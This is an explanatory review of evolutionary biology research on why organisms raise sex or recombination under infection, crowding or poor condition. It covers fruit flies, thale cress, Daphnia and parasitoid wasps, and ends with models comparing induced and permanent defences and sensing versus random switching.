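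The best available evidence for the theory comes from microbes, fungi and plants. *Condition-dependent sex* cites it to support the prediction that individuals in poor condition should have more sex. Otto proposes an experiment that could distinguish a response to an inherited fault from a response to shared hardship. Researchers would take lines adapted to two different environments and raise each line in both. If the abandon-ship effect has shaped their behaviour, each line should invest more in sex in the environment it is badly adapted to. A line that simply has a lot of sex would do so in both environments, and a shared response to hardship would increase sex in both lines in the harsher environment.

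## Raising recombination after infection without switching to sex

Fruit flies already reproduce sexually, so an infected female can't switch to sex. She could still give her offspring more new gene combinations if more of her eggs carried recombinant chromosomes, which combine stretches from both of her copies of a chromosome. *Fruit flies diversify their offspring in response to parasite infection* (Singh, Criscoe and colleagues, 2015) found that infected females had more recombinant offspring. Biologists call this plastic recombination, meaning that the rate changes within an individual's lifetime.

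An infected fly would lose less by raising recombination than a clonal organism would by switching to sex. She already has sons and finds mates, so her main additional loss is the breakup of gene combinations that worked.

### Counting recombinant flies

The team used two recessive mutations on the same chromosome: *ebony*, which changes body colour, and *rough*, which changes eye texture. Each shows only in a fly with two copies. Each test female had both mutations on one copy of the chromosome and neither on the other. Her mates had both mutations on both copies, so the offspring's appearance showed which variants had come from their mother. Offspring with only one of the two traits had inherited a recombinant chromosome. Why Evolution Is True's *Why sex?* (2015) gives the normal share of such offspring as about 20%. It would be 50% if the genes were on different chromosomes.

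In *Fruit flies diversify their offspring when sick*, Singh and Schlenke report that adult females infected with live bacteria produced a larger share of recombinant offspring. Two distantly related species of bacteria had similar effects, and several strains of fly responded alike. A sterile wound or an injection of heat-killed bacteria had no such effect. The team also exposed larvae to parasitic wasps, which attack fly larvae in nature. Females that fought off the wasps later had more recombinant offspring than unexposed females. Larvae do not yet make eggs, so some effect of the attack must last through metamorphosis.

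The evidence was stronger for the wasps (P = 0.0002) than for the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* (P = 0.03). Both results come from one stretch of one chromosome, and *Why sex?* calls for testing the rest of the genome.

### More crossovers or more recombinant eggs

Chromosomes exchange stretches, or cross over, during meiosis, the cell divisions that produce eggs and sperm. A female can have more recombinant young without more crossovers if recombinant chromosomes are more likely than others to end up in her eggs, a bias geneticists call transmission distortion. Suppose a crossover falls between the genes *ebony* and *rough* in 40% of her meioses. Each meiosis makes four chromosome copies, the crossover makes two of them recombinant, and only one of the four ends up in the egg. If chance decides which one, 20% of her eggs are recombinant. If a recombinant copy gets into the egg 60% of the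 time when there has been a crossover, 24% of her eggs are recombinant.

Timing helps to distinguish transmission distortion from increased crossing over. Crossing over takes place four to five days before a fly lays the egg, so eggs laid sooner than that after an infection had finished crossing over before the mother was infected. Additional crossovers can't explain a rise in recombinants among them. Singh and colleagues concluded that the response seemed to come from transmission distortion rather than increased crossing over. Singh and Schlenke more cautiously wrote that additional crossovers were not the only cause. The timing test can't distinguish the two explanations in flies attacked by wasps, because those females formed all their eggs after the attack.

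Nobody knows how a fly would favour recombinant chromosomes. Gratias and Geffroy (2020), in *Deciphering the Impact of a Bacterial Infection on Meiotic Recombination in Arabidopsis*, point out that recombinant eggs or sperm might instead survive better than the others. Differences in offspring survival could also distort the counts. For example, if 1,000 offspring include 200 recombinants and 400 double mutants, and a tenth of the double mutants die before the count, the share of recombinants rises from 20% to 20.8%.

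### *Wolbachia*, mosquitoes and mice

Later work on flies found that recombination increased in only some parts of the genome. Singh (2019), in *Wolbachia Infection Associated with Increased Recombination in Drosophila*, studied eight strains with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells and passes from mother to offspring. Infected flies had more recombinant offspring for one chromosome interval but not for another. They also had more offspring in total, so poor condition does not explain the increase in recombination. *Diet-induced changes in titer support a discrete response of Wolbachia-associated plastic recombination* (2021) tested whether recombination depends on the amount of *Wolbachia*, and the results favoured a response to its presence instead.

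Zilio, Moesch and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of parasite infection on the recombination rate of the mosquito*, report that recombination also increased in female *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes infected with a microsporidian. They mention that the recombination rate of red flour beetles rose over several generations of coevolution with a microsporidian, but that was an evolved change in the rate, not a response by individuals to infection.

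Dumont and colleagues (2015) infected male mice with the bacterium that causes Lyme disease and located crossovers using a protein that marks them. Gratias and Geffroy report that neither the number of crossovers nor their distribution changed. Because the method examines meiosis in males, it would miss a bias in which chromosomes enter the egg.

### Recombination in infected leaves

The first evidence from plants concerned body cells. Lucht, Mauch-Mani and colleagues (2002), in *Pathogen stress increases somatic recombination frequency in Arabidopsis*, used thale cress, a common laboratory plant, carrying a broken gene for the enzyme GUS. A cell can restore this gene when it repairs its DNA by copying from a similar stretch, and a stain then shows the cell and its descendants as a coloured patch. The team sprayed seedlings with *Peronospora parasitica*, a fungus-like pathogen. Weitzman (2002),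 in *Stress-induced recombination*, reports that infected plants had almost twice as many patches. Chemicals and mutations that switch on the plant's defences without a pathogen also increased recombination.

Kovalchuk, Kovalchuk, Kalck and colleagues (2003), in *Pathogen-induced systemic plant signal triggers DNA rearrangements*, showed that in tobacco infected with tobacco mosaic virus, recombination also increased in leaves the virus had not reached. Gratias and Geffroy describe how experimenters established this for tobacco and thale cress by grafting plants or by removing the infected leaves a few hours after adding virus. An unidentified signal moves through the plant faster than the virus does.

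But somatic recombination, which occurs in body cells, reaches the next generation only if the altered cell has descendants that form pollen or eggs, so a patch confined to a leaf is lost when the leaf dies. Inheritance is more likely in plants than in animals, because flowers form late from tissue that has already been growing for weeks. Somatic recombination usually repairs accidental breaks in DNA, whereas in meiosis the cell cuts its own chromosomes and repairs many of the cuts with the matching chromosome from the other parent. The broken GUS gene detects exchange between two pieces of one gene, so even a large increase in that exchange need not bring the two parents' variants into new combinations.

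Evidence from the offspring of infected tobacco plants is more relevant to evolution. Gratias and Geffroy cite a threefold increase in the number of young plants with a rearranged marker gene. In another experiment, the offspring of infected plants had six to eight times as many rearrangements in genes related to a gene for resistance to the virus, but no increase in the other DNA regions examined. These studies counted altered offspring and did not observe meiosis.

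### A direct test in pollen

Gratias and Geffroy observed the products of meiosis in thale cress plants whose four pollen grains from each meiosis stay attached. The plants carried genes for three fluorescent colours along one chromosome, so a crossover between two of those genes changed the pattern of colours among the four grains. The researchers sprayed the leaves with the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* three times over 16 days, protecting the flowers, and examined about 500 to 800 sets of grains per treatment in each of two plant lines.

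The infection made the plants visibly ill and shortened their flower stems, but recombination did not rise significantly in any of the four intervals. The distances below are in centimorgans, where one centimorgan corresponds to about 1% recombinants over short distances. The last column gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative change, calculated from the published standard errors.

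| Interval | Resistance genes | Healthy | Infected | Largest increase compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I5a | Cluster of 19 | 26.9 | 23.4 | About 3% |
| I5b | 2 | 11.9 | 12.8 | About 34% |
| I5c | 1 | 5.7 | 6.2 | About 43% |
| I5d | None | 8.7 | 7.4 | About 9% |

Gratias and Geffroy say only that they would have detected a two- to threefold increase. Their figures seem to rule out much smaller increases too, most clearly in the interval with the cluster of resistance genes, where new combinations might be most useful. But the pollen came from two infected and two healthy plants per line, and the standard errors don't account for differences between plants. The experiment also can't detect a response in female meiosis, or a bias in which pollen grains fertilise eggs. The results are therefore compatible with an increase in recombinant offspring by the route Singh and colleagues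 propose for flies.

### Why paired chromosomes are an obstacle

In haploids, a gene that raises recombination when its carrier is in poor condition can spread by the abandon-ship effect. Agrawal, Hadany and Otto (2005) found in *The Evolution of Plastic Recombination* that such a gene generally doesn't spread in diploids, such as flies and thale cress, because poor condition doesn't show which chromosome copy is worse.

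Suppose A is a good variant, a is a bad one, and all Aa females are in poor condition. A modifier M raises recombination in these females from 10% to 30%. M is on the same chromosome as a in half of them and on the same chromosome as A in the other half. Each group contributes 100 eggs that carry M.

| Where M is in the mother | Eggs with M and A at 10% recombination | Eggs with M and A at 30% recombination |
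|---|---|---|
| On the chromosome with a | 10 | 30 |
| On the chromosome with A | 90 | 70 |
| Both kinds of mother | 100 | 100 |

Recombination separates M from a in some mothers and from A in others, and the two effects cancel. If selection has already made M more common alongside A, additional recombination breaks up more pairs of M and A than it creates.

Plastic recombination could also spread because it breaks up bad combinations of other genes, whether or not the modifier changes partners. But recombination between two genes matters only in individuals with two different variants of each, AaBb. These individuals usually all have the same fitness, so their condition can't indicate when to recombine more. Agrawal and colleagues needed additional assumptions to get around this, such as a different recombination rate in animals with chromosomes AB and ab than in animals with Ab and aB.

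### Models with a third gene or changing parasites

With a third gene, differences in fitness can provide some of the missing information. Rybnikov, Frenkel and Korol (2020), in *The evolutionary advantage of fitness-dependent recombination in diploids*, modelled an infinite population in which harmful mutations a, b and c keep arising. AaBbCc individuals are usually less fit than AaBbCC individuals, but recombination matters in both. A modifier that raises recombination mainly in the less fit type breaks up poor combinations while preserving better ones.

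Such a modifier never beat the best constant rate with two genes under selection, but it often did with three, provided that the mutations did more harm together than their separate effects would predict. Where the best constant rate was zero, the plastic modifier beat that rate in about 23% of cases when unlinked to the three genes and about 79% when close to them on the same chromosome.

These percentages make the advantage look larger than it is. A reduction in fitness of about one part in 100 million to one in 10 billion stopped the linked modifier from spreading, and an even smaller reduction stopped the unlinked one. In real populations, chance usually outweighs selection this weak unless there are at least tens of millions of breeding individuals. Selection was weak because the unhealthy genotypes in which the modifier acted were very rare.

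*Selection for Plastic, Pathogen-Inducible Recombination in a Red Queen Model* (Rybnikov, Frenkel and colleagues, 2021) examined the case where parasites can make vulnerable genotypes common. Hosts and parasites were diploid and always sexual, and two genes in each determined whether an infection succeeded. Under one strategy, hosts recombined more as parasites able to infect them became more common, and under the other they did so only once infected. Two genes were enough here, probably because the same AaBb host can be safe in one generation and vulnerable in another.

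Selection favoured plastic recombination over the best constant rate in about 9 to 11% of the parameter combinations that produced regular cycles. Responding to the risk of infection worked more often than responding to infection itself. When selection was so weak that no constant rate above zero could persist, plastic recombination still spread in 34 to 37% of cases.

In the most successful response, however, rates were only 0.25 percentage points above or below the best constant rate. Larger responses moved the population's average further from that rate. Starting from 20% recombinants, an experiment would need roughly 100,000 offspring in each group to reliably detect this difference of half a percentage point. The increases researchers have detected in flies are therefore probably much larger than the most successful response in the model.

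### Adaptation or side effect

DNA damage and its repair could explain much of the evidence from plants. Song and Bent (2014), in *Microbial pathogens trigger host DNA double strand breaks*, found that several kinds of pathogen break the DNA of plant cells, and cells repair some of these breaks by recombination. Gamma rays and ultraviolet light also raise recombination in parts of the plant they did not strike, so the signal that travels through the plant isn't specific to disease.

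Chemicals that activate the plant's defences also raise recombination, so the pathogen itself doesn't have to cause the damage. Gratias and Geffroy mention a mutant with overactive defences that accumulates DNA damage in its leaves. Yao, Kathiria and Kovalchuk (2013), in *A systemic increase in the recombination frequency upon local infection of Arabidopsis*, discuss RAD51D, a protein that helps repair DNA by recombination and also helps switch on defence genes. A plant could therefore recombine more as a by-product of fighting an infection.

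Infection doesn't always raise recombination in plants. *Suppression of different classes of somatic mutations in Arabidopsis* reports that *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that inserts its own DNA into plant cells, lowered somatic recombination. Only live strains with the genes for inserting DNA had this effect, which suggests that a pathogen can change the recombination rate for reasons unrelated to any benefit to its host.

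The fly results are harder to attribute to damage alone. Wounds and dead bacteria had no effect, and broken DNA would more obviously cause extra crossovers than a bias towards recombinant eggs. But *Recombination rate plasticity* (Stevison, Sefick and colleagues, 2017) reviews a century of experiments in which temperature, age and starvation also changed recombination in flies. Infection may simply disturb egg production as these do. The increase with *Wolbachia* in flies that had more young also doesn't fit well with a response that evolved to rescue the offspring of sick mothers.

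If raising recombination after infection is an adaptation, it should help the offspring when they meet parasites. Nobody had tested this in the flies when the study came out, which Schlenke told National Geographic "does seem like a gap." Rybnikov and colleagues cite work from 2010 that hints at a benefit in tobacco. The offspring of plants infected with tobacco mosaic virus had more recombination and greater resistance to viruses, bacteria and fungi. But resistance to such different pathogens looks more like a general strengthening of the plants' defences than the result of new combinations of resistance genes. New combinations would more likely protect some of the offspring against particular strains.

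## Dormancy, timing and mating costs as other explanations

A tendency to have sex under stress could evolve even if new gene combinations never helped offspring cope with stress. One reason is that in many species only sexually produced eggs survive the winter. Another is that sex causes the smallest loss of offspring when clones have stopped multiplying, which tends to happen when the water is crowded and mates are easy to find.

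### Eggs that survive the winter

Gerber, Kokko and colleagues (2018) argue in *Daphnia invest in sexual reproduction when its relative costs are reduced* that in a seasonal pond, the best measure of a clone's success is how many sexual resting eggs it has produced by the end of the season. A clone that never makes any has no descendants the next year, however fast it grew in summer. Selection would therefore preserve the autumn switch to resting eggs even if every egg were an exact copy of its mother.

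The same reasoning predicts when the switch should happen. Suppose a clone starts with one female and doubles every week, and each female can leave two resting eggs when she switches. If all the females switch in week 10, they leave 2,048 eggs, compared with 8,192 if they wait until week 12. But if frost comes just after week 10 in half of all years, a clone that always waits leaves no eggs in those years.

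A clone could also split the risk. If half its females switch in week 10 and the rest wait, it leaves 5,120 eggs in a long season and 1,024 in a short one. Growth multiplies from year to year, so in the long run this equals about 2,290 eggs every year, slightly more than if every female switched in week 10. Biologists call this bet hedging, giving up some average success to avoid a disaster. Gerber, Booksmythe and Kokko (2018), in *Sex Allocation Theory for Facultatively Sexual Organisms Inhabiting Seasonal Environments*, apply the idea to the timing of sex, but the calculation above would be the same if the eggs were asexual.

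Aphids, whose sexual eggs survive freezing, and most *Daphnia* may switch to sex because it produces hardy eggs rather than because it produces varied offspring. This explanation doesn't apply to the worm *Strongyloides ratti*, because its sexual and clonal routes lead to the same kind of larva.

Dormancy explains when *Daphnia* have sex better than it explains why their resting eggs need to be fertilized. Some lines of *D. pulex* make resting eggs without sex, so they can survive the winter without males or mating. If dormancy were the only benefit of sex, these lines should replace the sexual ones wherever they arise. Many populations still make sexual eggs, so either asexual resting eggs are difficult to evolve or sexual eggs have some other advantage.

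### Sex when clones have stopped multiplying

A female that makes a sexual clutch gives up a clonal one, and the value of that clonal clutch depends on how many of the young would survive. In an uncrowded pool, for example, she might have 20 clonal young, half of which would live to lay two resting eggs each. By making a sexual clutch instead, she would give up 20 future resting eggs for two now. In a crowded pool, she might have only ten clonal young, one of which would survive to lay two resting eggs, so she would give up two future eggs for two now. She therefore loses almost nothing by reproducing sexually in the crowded pool, even though the sexual eggs are the same in both pools.

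To see whether wild *Daphnia* follow this pattern, Gerber and colleagues sampled *D. magna* in 11 rock pools on six Finnish islands every three or four days from 30 May to 28 July 2015. They measured density, counted the males and the females carrying resting eggs, and kept up to ten clonal mothers from each sample to count their young.

Sexual females were more common after periods of high density, when clonal clutches were small, and when the population was growing slowly or shrinking. A statistical model predicted that about 3% of females would have resting eggs at average density and clonal output, and about 14% if density at the previous visit was one standard deviation higher and clonal output was the same. Most samples contained some sexual females when average clonal output was below about 11.5 eggs. Males were also more common at high density, but their frequency was not significantly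 related to population growth, perhaps because they take about ten days to mature and then live for a long time.

Density peaked twice during those two months, and sex peaked with it, but the populations didn't die out after either peak. Gerber and colleagues take this as evidence that females weren't simply responding to the approach of uninhabitable conditions. The evidence is fairly weak because one summer is too short to establish how often drought follows crowding. Such pools often dry out in summer, and a response to crowding could be beneficial even if drought followed only occasionally.

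The link with slow growth is also hard to interpret, because sons and dormant eggs add nothing to current growth. More sex could therefore cause slower growth as well as result from it, as Gerber and colleagues acknowledge. They also couldn't measure the survival of young animals, which is what crowding should affect according to the theory.

Their laboratory experiment measured what individual females lose by reproducing sexually. They divided sisters from 22 clones between 18 and 6 hours of light a day and recorded every clutch for 35 days. Of the females that reproduced, 41 of 88 made at least one ephippium on short days, compared with 1 of 83 on long days. On short days, females that made an ephippium had 45 clonal young on average, and those that only cloned had 54. Females with a larger share of sexual clutches also had smaller clonal clutches, so making a sexual clutch seems to reduce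 the number of clonal young by more than one missed clutch would.

A loss of nine young out of 54 is much smaller than one might expect from the difference in size between clonal and sexual clutches. But each brood was removed at birth, so this figure excludes the grandchildren those nine daughters would have produced in a growing population. That additional loss should disappear with crowding.

Gerber and colleagues doubt that variety among the offspring explains why crowding triggers sex. The eggs hatch in a later season, when density is low again, so variation in tolerance of crowding would not help them. This is a good argument against variety as a remedy for crowding itself, but a weaker one against the abandon-ship effect, which requires only that some mothers are in poor condition because of inherited faults that would still be harmful next year. It is also weaker against parasites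 as an explanation, since the sexual offspring from Leitholm resisted the next year's parasites better than clones did.

Switching to sex when it sacrifices the fewest clonal offspring could also explain some responses to infection. A sick female with small clonal broods gives up less by making two resting eggs than a healthy female does, so she might switch even if her genes had nothing to do with her illness. This explains less well why *D. dentifera* mothers infected with the fungus have extra sons. A mother who has a son instead of a daughter gives up that daughter's descendants, and a daughter who doesn't inherit the infection can still found a thriving clone.

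Lever, Drapes and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about costs in *Condition-dependent sexual reproduction is driven by benefits, not costs of sex*. They varied food and day length for several genotypes. Less food and longer days led to more sexual eggs and relatively more investment in males. Higher production of sexual eggs was associated with less clonal reproduction, but investment in males increased with clonal fecundity across genotypes. They concluded that the amount of sex depends mainly on its benefits in a given situation, not its immediate costs.

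The food result doesn't separate the two explanations well, because scarce food also makes a clonal brood less valuable. Lever and colleagues use "fitness-associated sex" more broadly than Hadany and Otto, to include sex under stress generally.

### Finding a mate

Mates are also easier to find when many individuals are ready to mate at the same time. Suppose a different tenth of a population is ready in each of ten weeks. If encounters are proportional to the number of possible pairs, each week has a hundredth as many encounters as a single week in which everyone is ready, and the ten weeks together have a tenth as many. A *Daphnia* female also can't produce a mate on demand, because a son takes longer to mature than she takes to make her next clutch.

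People often describe facultative sex as the best of both worlds, since occasional sex can bring nearly all the genetic benefits of constant sex while avoiding most of its drawbacks. But many models leave out whether individuals have sex at the same time, whether they can find mates, and whether sex is tied to dormancy. Kokko (2019), in *When Synchrony Makes the Best of Both Worlds Even Better*, argues that theorists have paid too little attention to these factors. Boulton (2025), in *Is facultative sex the best of both worlds in the parasitoid wasp*, writes that Kokko showed that synchronised sex helps a facultative population resist takeover by lines that only clone themselves.

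Season and crowding are good signals for synchrony because they reach the whole population at once. Infection does this only at the height of an epidemic. A female that turned sexual because she fell ill in early June might find no males. It would be safer for her to respond to illness by investing more in sex during a season when her neighbours are already sexual. The Indiana flasks reproduced that situation with short days and crowding. The risk is smaller for females that can go back to cloning if no mate appears.

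### Resting eggs as an archive

Auld, Brand and Bussière (2023), in *The timings of host diapause and epidemic progression mediate host genetic diversity*, studied what happens to a population when sex comes before or after an epidemic. Diapause is the dormancy of the resting eggs. In April 2015 they stocked 20 outdoor tanks of 1,000 litres with the same 12 *D. magna* genotypes from Leitholm, ten animals of each, and with 100 million *Pasteuria* spores. They counted infected animals and females with resting eggs every week for four seasons, which gave them 80 epidemics. Each May from the second year on, they genotyped 18 to 25 animals per tank.

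For each tank and year, the study identified the dates by which half of the season's sex and half of its infection had occurred. Tanks where sex came early relative to the epidemic had higher genetic diversity the following May, probably because the early eggs preserved genotypes that the epidemic later removed. Tanks with higher diversity in May had smaller epidemics that year.

Both effects were modest. A difference of one standard deviation in timing was associated with a difference of 0.27 standard deviations in diversity (P = 0.042), and a difference of one standard deviation in diversity was associated with a difference of 0.36 standard deviations in the size of the next epidemic (P = 0.007). Multiplying them gives an effect of timing on the size of the next epidemic of only about 0.1 standard deviations.

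Early resting eggs therefore have two opposing effects on disease. They bring back susceptible genotypes, as the earlier field studies at Leitholm suggested, but they also make the population more varied. In the tanks, variety seems to have mattered more. Auld and colleagues suggest that parasites spread less easily between dissimilar hosts, and that offspring from survivors' eggs may resist last year's parasites better than next year's, because *Pasteuria* keeps evolving while the eggs lie on the bottom.

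The timing of sex predicted diversity better than the amount of sex did. Auld and colleagues compared three statistical models, with lower scores again being better. The model with timing alone scored 680.4, the model with both timing and amount scored 681.8, and the model with amount alone scored 684.8. They conclude that diversity depends on when the hosts enter dormancy, not on the total amount of recombination.

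The experiment can't support the second half of that conclusion, because it measured diversity as expected heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random from the population are different variants. This depends only on how common each variant is, which random mating doesn't change. A pond with equal numbers of AAbb and aaBB clones has a value of 0.5 for each gene. If they mate at random for several generations, new combinations appear, but the value is still 0.5. So the measure could show that early eggs preserved variants, but it would miss the new combinations that recombination is supposed to provide.

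Every resting egg in these tanks was sexual, whether laid in May or September, so separating dormancy from recombination would have required clonal resting eggs in some of the tanks. The tanks with more sex also tended to have it earlier, which makes the effects of amount and timing hard to separate statistically.

The tank experiment provides a small piece of evidence that *Daphnia* reproduce sexually when doing so displaces little clonal reproduction. Auld and colleagues stirred half of the tanks every week to simulate environmental disturbance. They expected this stress to increase sex, but it reduced it. Stirring is known to lower the density of *Daphnia*, so the surviving animals may have had more room to clone themselves.

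### Why sex in poor condition is not more common

Models suggest that genes causing organisms to reproduce sexually when in poor condition should spread easily, but there are few good examples. *Condition-dependent sex* ends with this puzzle and considers whether related behaviour might exist in species that always reproduce sexually. Changes in recombination when flies are infected would be an example.

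Part of the answer is that few animals can choose between cloning and sex. JEB's *Why doesn’t thelytoky replace anisogamy?* attributes this to the halving of chromosomes in meiosis. If a species that depends on meiosis loses sex, its reproduction fails at once, so a female-only line can't get started. The barrier is particularly clear in mammals, because some genes work only if they come from the father. It looks less absolute elsewhere. Wilner, Bonduriansky and Burke (2025) point out in *Sexual conflict as a constraint on asexual reproduction* that eggs able to develop without sperm have evolved in animals many times and in many ways.

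One review proposes that males are part of the reason why facultative parthenogenesis rarely lasts. In this system, any female can reproduce with or without a male, and she needs no seasonal signal to switch. A female may gain by avoiding males, since mating can injure her or shorten her life, but a male can reproduce only by mating. If males evolve ways to force matings, females rarely clone themselves, and the ability to do so decays from disuse. If females become very good at resisting, they have only daughters, males die out, and the ability to have sex decays instead.

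The best evidence for mating costs comes from stick insects. In the Australian species *Extatosoma tiaratum*, far fewer of a female's clonal eggs hatched if she had grown up with males. Females that mated after they had begun laying clonal eggs laid fewer eggs and died earlier than females that reproduced only clonally. Young females of this species avoid the scent of males and can release a substance that repels them. But the sexual offspring of females that switched to sex seemed to survive better than clonal offspring, so it isn't clear that wild females would benefit from avoiding mating. In another Australian species, *Sipyloidea larryi*, mating had no detectable cost.

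Wilner and colleagues leave *Daphnia* out of their review because the hypothesis doesn't apply to it straightforwardly. *Daphnia* mothers start producing males in response to certain signals, so for much of the year there may be few males to interfere with cloning.

Hadany and Beker argued in 2007 that competition between males could also favour constant sex. Suppose half of all males carry a good gene variant, A, and win 80% of the matings. A sexual mother then has an 80% chance of a mate with A, compared with 50% if females mated at random. Mothers who carry A also benefit because their sons get 1.6 times the average number of matings. In the basic abandon-ship model, the fittest individuals lose by having sex because it separates them from their good genes. But they may gain from sex if it gives their sons many more offspring, in which case selection no longer favours sex only among the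 weak.

Occasional sex can also be more harmful than regular sex. Boulton studied *Lysiphlebus fabarum*, a wasp that lays its eggs in aphids and has both sexual and clonal populations. She offered males from a sexual population to females from seven clonal lines kept in the laboratory for 7 to 18 years. Females from every line mated. Genetic tests detected both the clonal and the sexual variant of a marker gene in 19 of the 30 broods tested, so many of these supposedly asexual wasps had used the sperm.

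About 40% of the daughters of mated clonal mothers failed to parasitise any aphids, significantly more than among the daughters of unmated clonal mothers (P = 0.006). Mating didn't significantly increase the mothers' own risk of failing as parasites. Some of the mated mothers' daughters may have had three sets of chromosomes instead of two, or mating may have broken up gene combinations that had worked well in the clones.

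The wasps in the always-sexual population had more young than either group, and produced as many daughters as the clonal wasps despite also having sons. Boulton concludes that the clonal females who mated had the disadvantages of both sexual and clonal reproduction. However, the males came from a separate population, and sex between closer relatives might do less damage. The genetic tests also pooled up to ten wasps at a time, so they don't show which daughters were produced sexually. If many of the mated mothers' daughters were clones, the failure rate among the sexually produced ones could be well above 40%.

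*The consequences of facultative sex in a prey adapting to predation* reports a similar disadvantage in an evolution experiment. Some prey populations kept both sexual and asexual offspring after each episode of sex, while others kept only the sexual ones. The mixed populations ended up less fit and had a sharper trade-off between defense against predators and competitive ability. One proposed reason is that useful variants in separate clonal lines compete instead of combining.

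These explanations apply to different organisms. Meiosis and conflict with males may explain why few animals can clone themselves, but they explain little about why *Daphnia*, which can clone itself or reproduce sexually, waits until autumn to have sex. Dormancy is a more likely explanation, because a weak female that has sex in May produces two eggs that won't hatch until a later year, however good their genes are.

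### An experiment to separate the explanations

Any of these explanations could account for a female's response to crowding, so a useful experiment would track which lines become more common over several years. *D. pulex* is suitable because some of its lines make sexual resting eggs and others make clonal ones. Researchers could stock outdoor ponds with both kinds, including clones that switch at different densities. They would thin out the *Daphnia* in half of the ponds so that cloning remained advantageous, then add a parasite that infects particular host genotypes to half of the thinned ponds and half of the unthinned ones. Every pond would freeze or dry out once a year.

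| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Dormancy alone | Lines with clonal resting eggs do at least as well as sexual lines in every pond |
| Cheap timing | Lines that switch when crowded gain in the crowded ponds and lose in the thinned ones, whether or not their resting eggs are sexual |
| Protection by rare genotypes | Sexual lines gain in ponds with parasites but not in ponds without them |
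| Abandon-ship effect | Among sexual lines, genes that increase sex mainly in weak genotypes spread, even where density and parasites stay the same |

Testing whether infection triggers sex needs a separate laboratory experiment. Researchers could ration the food of healthy females until their clonal broods were as small as those of infected females from the same clone. If the infected females still made more resting eggs, small broods couldn't be the reason. This would be strong evidence for a response to infection, because hunger encourages sex and the rationed females would probably make more resting eggs than usual.

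## When variety made after an attack beats variety kept at all times

A lineage that switches to sex only when parasites attack avoids the disadvantages of sex in years without parasites. But it enters each epidemic as near-identical clones, and loses some of them before new genotypes appear. Whether making variety after an attack is better than keeping it at all times depends mainly on how often attacks come, how much fitness a population loses by keeping variety, and how long the response takes.

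Much of the relevant theory comes from research on immune defences, which involve a similar choice. Constitutive defences, such as skin and many plant toxins, work all the time, while induced defences, such as antibodies, appear only after an infection.

### Permanent and induced defences

Shudo and Iwasa (2001), in *Inducible defense against pathogens and parasites*, calculated which mix of defences costs a host least. In their model, a pathogen starts at abundance N₀ and grows at rate r. A permanent defence of strength z slows it from the start, while an induced defence of strength x begins to work only after a delay, L. Their Japanese summary of the model, *生体防御*, gives the total cost as

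c₀z + p × (c₁x + K × pathogen load)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the costs of one unit of each defence, p is the probability of an attack, and K is the damage per unit of pathogen load, which is the pathogen's abundance added up over time. The z term always applies, but everything in the brackets applies only if an attack comes.

The permanent defence alone is optimal over a wider range of conditions when attacks are more likely or more harmful, the pathogen starts out more abundant or grows faster, or the induced defence takes longer to start. Tiffin (2006) cites several other models in which induced defences do better if defence itself reduces fitness or attacks are unlikely.

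The delay can matter a great deal. Suppose r = 0.1, N₀ and K are both 1, and one unit of investment in either defence lowers the pathogen's growth rate by 1. If the host uses only one defence, at its best strength, and the delay is 1, the induced defence leaves the host better off as long as the chance of attack is below about 44%. With a delay of 10, the chance of attack must be below about 2%.

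In real organisms an induced response often takes several hours to several days, according to *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence*. A permanent defence can protect the host in the meantime, which is one reason to have both.

An induced defence can evolve to become partly permanent when attacks are frequent. Zhou, Arunkumar and colleagues (2024) exposed three populations of fruit flies to a parasitic wasp in every generation and kept three others free of wasps (*The evolution of constitutively active humoral immune defenses in Drosophila populations*). After 56 generations, about half of the larvae from the exposed populations could seal off and kill the wasp's egg, compared with less than 10% in the others. Many genes that ordinary larvae switch on after an attack were already partly active in the exposed populations before any wasp arrived.

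However, the induced response had also grown stronger and faster, so the permanent defence had not replaced it. The experiment compared wasps in every generation with no wasps, so it can't show how common attacks must be before a permanent defence is worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues also describe work by Westra and colleagues on bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Bacteria with high exposure evolved permanent changes in the surface receptors that the viruses use to enter, while low exposure favoured CRISPR, an immune system that bacteria can activate when infected.

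How long a pathogen stays also affects the best strategy. Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2016), in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*, compared strategies by the long-run growth rate of a population using each. A pathogen appears with probability α and disappears with probability β from one generation to the next, so it is present in α/(α + β) of all generations. When a pathogen leaves quickly, the best defence places almost no burden on the host until it is needed if the pathogen is rare, but every individual should keep a strong defence active if the pathogen is common.

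Pathogens that stay for many generations favour strategies that protect only part of the population. When such pathogens are common, the best strategy is bet hedging, in which individuals gain and lose protection at random. When they are very rare, individuals do better to gain protection only when the pathogen is present and pass it on to their offspring, as bacteria do with CRISPR. This second strategy is the closest to triggered sex, because an attack that lasts for many generations gives the descendants time to benefit.

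### Sensing a change or switching at random

Some clonal microbes keep variety without needing to sense a threat. A few *Escherichia coli* cells, for example, spontaneously enter a slow-growing state in which antibiotics are less likely to kill them. These cells leave fewer descendants while there is no antibiotic, but they can save the population when one arrives. The alternative is for each cell to sense the antibiotic and respond.

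In a standard model of this choice, the surroundings change at random between several states, and a different type of cell grows fastest in each. Sensing reduces growth all the time by an amount m, because cells have to maintain the machinery for it. If all states last equally long on average and all unsuited types grow equally slowly, sensing is better than the best rate of random switching when

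m < [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I] / τ

Here τ is the average duration of a state, Δ is the growth advantage of the type suited to the current state over the others, and H is the rate at which sensing cells switch to that type after a change. The quantity I measures how hard the next state is to predict. It is zero if there are only two states, since one always follows the other, and about 2.3 if any of ten states is equally likely to come next.

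Suppose there are only two states, a state lasts 100 days on average, and the type suited to the current state has a growth advantage of 1 a day. If sensing cells take one day on average to switch, sensing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the growth rate by less than 0.042 a day. If they take ten days, the limit falls to 0.025. With one-day switching and ten equally likely next states, the limit rises to 0.065, because random switching then produces more cells of the wrong types.

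If each of two states lasts 1,000 days, the limit with one-day switching is 0.0065. Rare changes therefore favour random switching over sensing, whereas rare attacks favour induced defences over permanent ones. The two results are compatible because rarity favours the option with the smaller burden in quiet periods, and that option differs between the models. In the switching model, cells switch less often when changes are rarer, so a population loses less through unsuited types, but the burden of sensing stays the same. In the model by Shudo and Iwasa, detecting the pathogen carries no burden, while a permanent defence of a given strength carries the same burden however rare attacks are.

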